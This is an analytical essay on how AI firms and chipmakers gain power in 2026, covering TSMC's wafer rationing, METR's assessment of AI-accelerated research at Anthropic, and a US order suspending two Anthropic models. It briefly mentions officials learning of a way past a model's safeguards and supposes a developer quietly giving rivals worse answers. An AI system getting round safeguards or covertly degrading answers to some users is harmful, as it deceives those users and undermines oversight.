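TSMC's output limited the growth of AI throughout 2026. In January, its managers said that wafers, rather than electricity, were the main bottleneck (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call). In June, CEO C.C. Wei told reporters that demand had outstripped supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also told shareholders that TSMC would take a long time to catch up and that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*).

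A company that holds its price steady during a shortage has to decide who gets the product. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers among general processors, Nvidia-style graphics chips and custom AI chips. TSMC doesn't simply accept customers' forecasts, because their total exceeds what he thinks the market needs. It also checks the progress of data centres so that its chips won't sit unused in a warehouse. These checks make sense for a company spending $60 billion a year, but a large cloud company with finished buildings will pass them more easily than a start-up. Wei denied that the largest customers were simply getting larger, saying that many new companies had entered the AI industry.

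Besides a finished wafer, an AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to fast memory. In July, Wei described TSMC's packaging capacity as so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". Memory makers, by contrast, responded to their own shortage by raising prices. Memory prices had risen every quarter since mid-2025, according to TrendForce (2025). Wei joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%. High prices at least let a newcomer with enough money buy memory at once, whereas a newcomer that TSMC turns down has to wait. But they also make large AI models more expensive to run for every company that hosts them.

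TSMC divides its wafers among chip designers, who sell chips mainly to cloud companies, which rent them to most AI developers. When chips are scarce, sellers at each step have reason to favour large, long-standing customers. A shortage can therefore limit the number of frontier developers even if the scaling laws would allow more. The scaling laws contribute to the shortage by raising demand, but supply is slow to respond because plants and manufacturing processes take years to develop. TSMC's next 3 nm plants should start volume production in 2027 and 2028, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

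*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly by October. That month, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build. He was open to different arrangements but insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant.

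## Judging when a strong market position becomes power

During the chip shortage of 2026, TSMC decided which customers got wafers but kept its prices stable. It had power over access and made little use of its power over prices. The dispute over AI involves at least four kinds of power:

- power over prices, which is market power in the economist's sense
- power over access, the ability to decide who gets a model or a chip, and on what terms
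- power over politics, the ability to shape laws and other public decisions
- power over force, the ability to compel people through courts, police and armies, or to supply or withhold the tools those bodies use

A company can have one kind of power without others. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives it a lot of power over prices, but the Dutch government decides whether ASML may ship the machines to China.

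### Powerful companies with thin margins

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have no power over prices but are still "immensely powerful". World output grows by 10% a year, from $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. (They call this nearly sevenfold growth, but it is about sixfold.) Four AI companies have automated roughly 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition with each other and with fast followers keeps their profit margins around 1%, similar to an American grocery chain's, so each earns $100 billion. That is about 0.015% of world output, a smaller share than Google's profit today. Most of the benefit goes to customers, and wealth inequality may fall.

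Goldstein and Salib don't explain where the immense power would come from. Given their numbers, one possible source is political influence, because the $100 million that Leading the Future started with would be only 0.1% of one company's annual profit. Another is even slight market power, because a 1% price rise that customers accepted would double a company's profit.

Power over access would depend on how easily customers could switch. A threat to cut off a bank would be weak if the bank could move to another developer's model within a week. But the threat would be serious if the bank had spent years building its software around one model, even in a market with four competitors and low margins. Low margins are therefore good evidence that a company lacks power over prices, but poor evidence that it lacks other kinds of power.

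### Better models that build better models

A market position is more likely to become lasting power if the firm's lead compounds. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market for AI models could tip, meaning that one firm's advantage grows until that firm has most of the market. Using AI for AI research could cause this. A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, so it finishes the next model sooner, and that model does the same work better.

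The best evidence that this is happening is a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

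The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of either range, there is hardly any acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

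Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought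 Anthropic already had.

Anthropic said in its amended prospectus of 10 November that it had met its early warning threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, which suggests that Anthropic could have said so earlier.

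### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose methods and compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing as before. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, because they would supply all of the extra progress.

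Finding better methods takes compute too, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a very simple model in which research labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

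The square root also limits the loop. If AI made the researchers another nine times as productive, methods would improve only three times as fast, unless the developer also got more compute. A rival with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the compute for experiments would improve its methods half as fast. The AI researchers also run on chips that the developer could otherwise use to run experiments or serve paying customers. Faster research therefore makes compute more valuable, which supports Amodei's view that power goes to whoever has the most chips.

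Human work could be another limit. Kwa, whose modelling some colleagues at METR dispute, points out that faster coding can raise output only so much if other work is a strict bottleneck. Researchers who spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to test could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year is a short time for judging whether one company can gain a permanent lead.

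Leaked methods would also weaken the loop, because followers can often copy a method in less time than the leader took to find it. Anthropic's redactions suggest it believes rivals could use what METR saw.

### When a six-month lead widens

Whether a lead compounds depends mostly on what rivals do. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, both have been improving at the same speed, and the leader then doubles its speed. The table shows their positions one year later. The gap in capability is measured in months of progress at the old speed. The lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present abilities.

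| What the follower does | Gap in capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old speed | 18 months of progress | 9 months |
| Doubles its speed six months after the leader did | 12 months of progress | 6 months |
| Doubles its speed at the same time as the leader | 6 months of progress | 3 months |

If the follower never speeds up, the gap and the lag keep growing. If it enters the same loop six months later and repeats the leader's progress, the lag stays at six months however fast the loop runs. But the faster both improve, the more progress those six months represent. If both eventually improved at ten times the old speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old speed, which could matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a war.

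The lag between the leader and the follower shrinks if both speed up at once, which could happen if the leader sold its newest model and the follower's researchers used it. A leader that wants its advantage to compound therefore has a reason to keep its best model private.

Followers seem to have sped up too. The best open models were about three months behind the frontier in both October 2025 and December 2026. If the frontier had doubled its speed between those dates while followers kept their old pace, the lag would have grown to about eight and a half months. This is fairly good evidence against a runaway lead so far, though it covers only released models.

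Money can also compound. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a flywheel in which more revenue pays for more compute. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. But Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in August to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of between two- and threefold a year. That is still very fast, but Anthropic no longer looks like it is leaving its competitors behind.

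### Wealth and bargaining power

How much power AI companies could gain depends on how much of the world's work AI does. Korinek and Vipra consider a future AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The market for AI models would then be the whole economy, and they expect that concentration in that market would give the companies that control it unprecedented social and political power. They also cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. If that estimate is right, which companies lead the industry would matter little to most people outside it.

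Amodei (2026) discusses AI near the top of that range in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay describes systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The chips used to train such a system could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote in January that it could be one or two years away, or considerably longer.

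AI that can do most work could weaken ordinary people's bargaining position even if they keep the vote. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers, so even people who own very little can put pressure on those in charge by refusing to cooperate. If a few owners of data centres could supply most of the labour, a strike would cost employers much less. Governments would also collect less tax from wages and rely more on a handful of companies for revenue, which would make those companies' objections to a law harder to ignore.

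In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, workers could lose their leverage even if no AI company had a monopoly and margins were only 1%, because that leverage depends on whether anyone needs the workers. Cheap AI might still make them better off as consumers.

Thin margins would also weaken the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits. A 50% tax on the four companies' profits would raise $200 billion a year, or 0.03% of world output. A 5% tax on their revenue would raise $2 trillion, but companies with 1% margins would have to pass nearly all of it on to customers.

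Other remedies, such as mandatory testing, give governments more control over AI companies. Critics such as Sacks expect the leading companies to shape those rules and gain from them. Amodei partly agrees. In his January essay, he says that regulations commonly backfire or worsen the problem they are meant to solve, and he recommends limited rules until there is evidence for stronger ones. But five months later he proposed giving the government power to block releases. If mandatory testing reduced the number of developers from five to two, governments would find those two harder to discipline, even if neither had lobbied for the rule.

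### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government showed in June that it could, within hours, take away a company's control over who uses its models. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were American. Its other models stayed available.

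ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story from that evening, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The government issued it ten days after the president's order on voluntary vetting. Anthropic had released Fable that week as a limited version of Mythos, which it was already keeping from most customers because of that model's hacking abilities.

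The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen involved only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that recalling models for such narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This is the company's account, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

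On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. The government therefore gained a role in launching them.

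OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, but it obeyed the US government's order the same evening. It controlled access only as long as the government allowed. The same order would have had much less effect on an open-weight model or a developer in China. Governments outside the United States had no comparable power over Anthropic, and their citizens lost access too.

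Critics of Amodei's testing proposal can point to June as a preview of how officials would use the power to block a model. Anthropic still argued that the government should have that power, but under a law requiring a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because the government used the power in June without any such law. A statute that made officials give reasons would have restrained them, though a badly written one could still make such orders routine.

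Anthropic had tested its power over the government earlier in the year, when it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist, due to take effect later in the year (Dey, Dastin and Thomas (2026), in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, give this background). A government can do this and still get what its military needs if other frontier developers can supply it. If there were only one, that company's refusal would come close to a veto over military policy. The veto would belong to an unelected company, even if some people would welcome it on those two uses.

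### Signs that market position is becoming power

A price rise that customers accept without leaving would be the simplest sign, but Anthropic was cutting prices in the third quarter of 2026.

Withheld models are harder to interpret because developers need time to test a model, and a dangerous one may be best kept private. The measure to track is how long a developer uses a model for its own research before selling it. If that period keeps growing while the public lag between leaders and followers stays the same, the leaders may be gaining an advantage that ordinary comparisons miss. Outside evaluators could measure this period, but METR had to let Anthropic redact non-public information from its assessment. A developer that withholds a model for safety should be willing to let evaluators publish how long it has been using the model, even if the methods stay secret.

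Selective access becomes more worrying when the criteria are secret. A bank that gets a much better model months before its competitors could take their customers, so every bank would have a reason to please whoever decides who gets access, whether a developer or an official. Warning signs would include customers losing access after criticising a developer, or a developer quietly giving worse answers to its rivals. Anthropic's abandoned policy against distillation came close to the second.

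Governments' dependence on AI suppliers will be clearest in disputes. The American blacklist suggests that officials thought they could manage without Anthropic, while Britain has only begun to work out how losing access to frontier models would affect it. For each important public use of AI, a government could publish how many suppliers can do the job and how long switching would take. If only one supplier could do the job and switching would take several years, that supplier could resist a tax, an inspection or a court order by threatening to leave.
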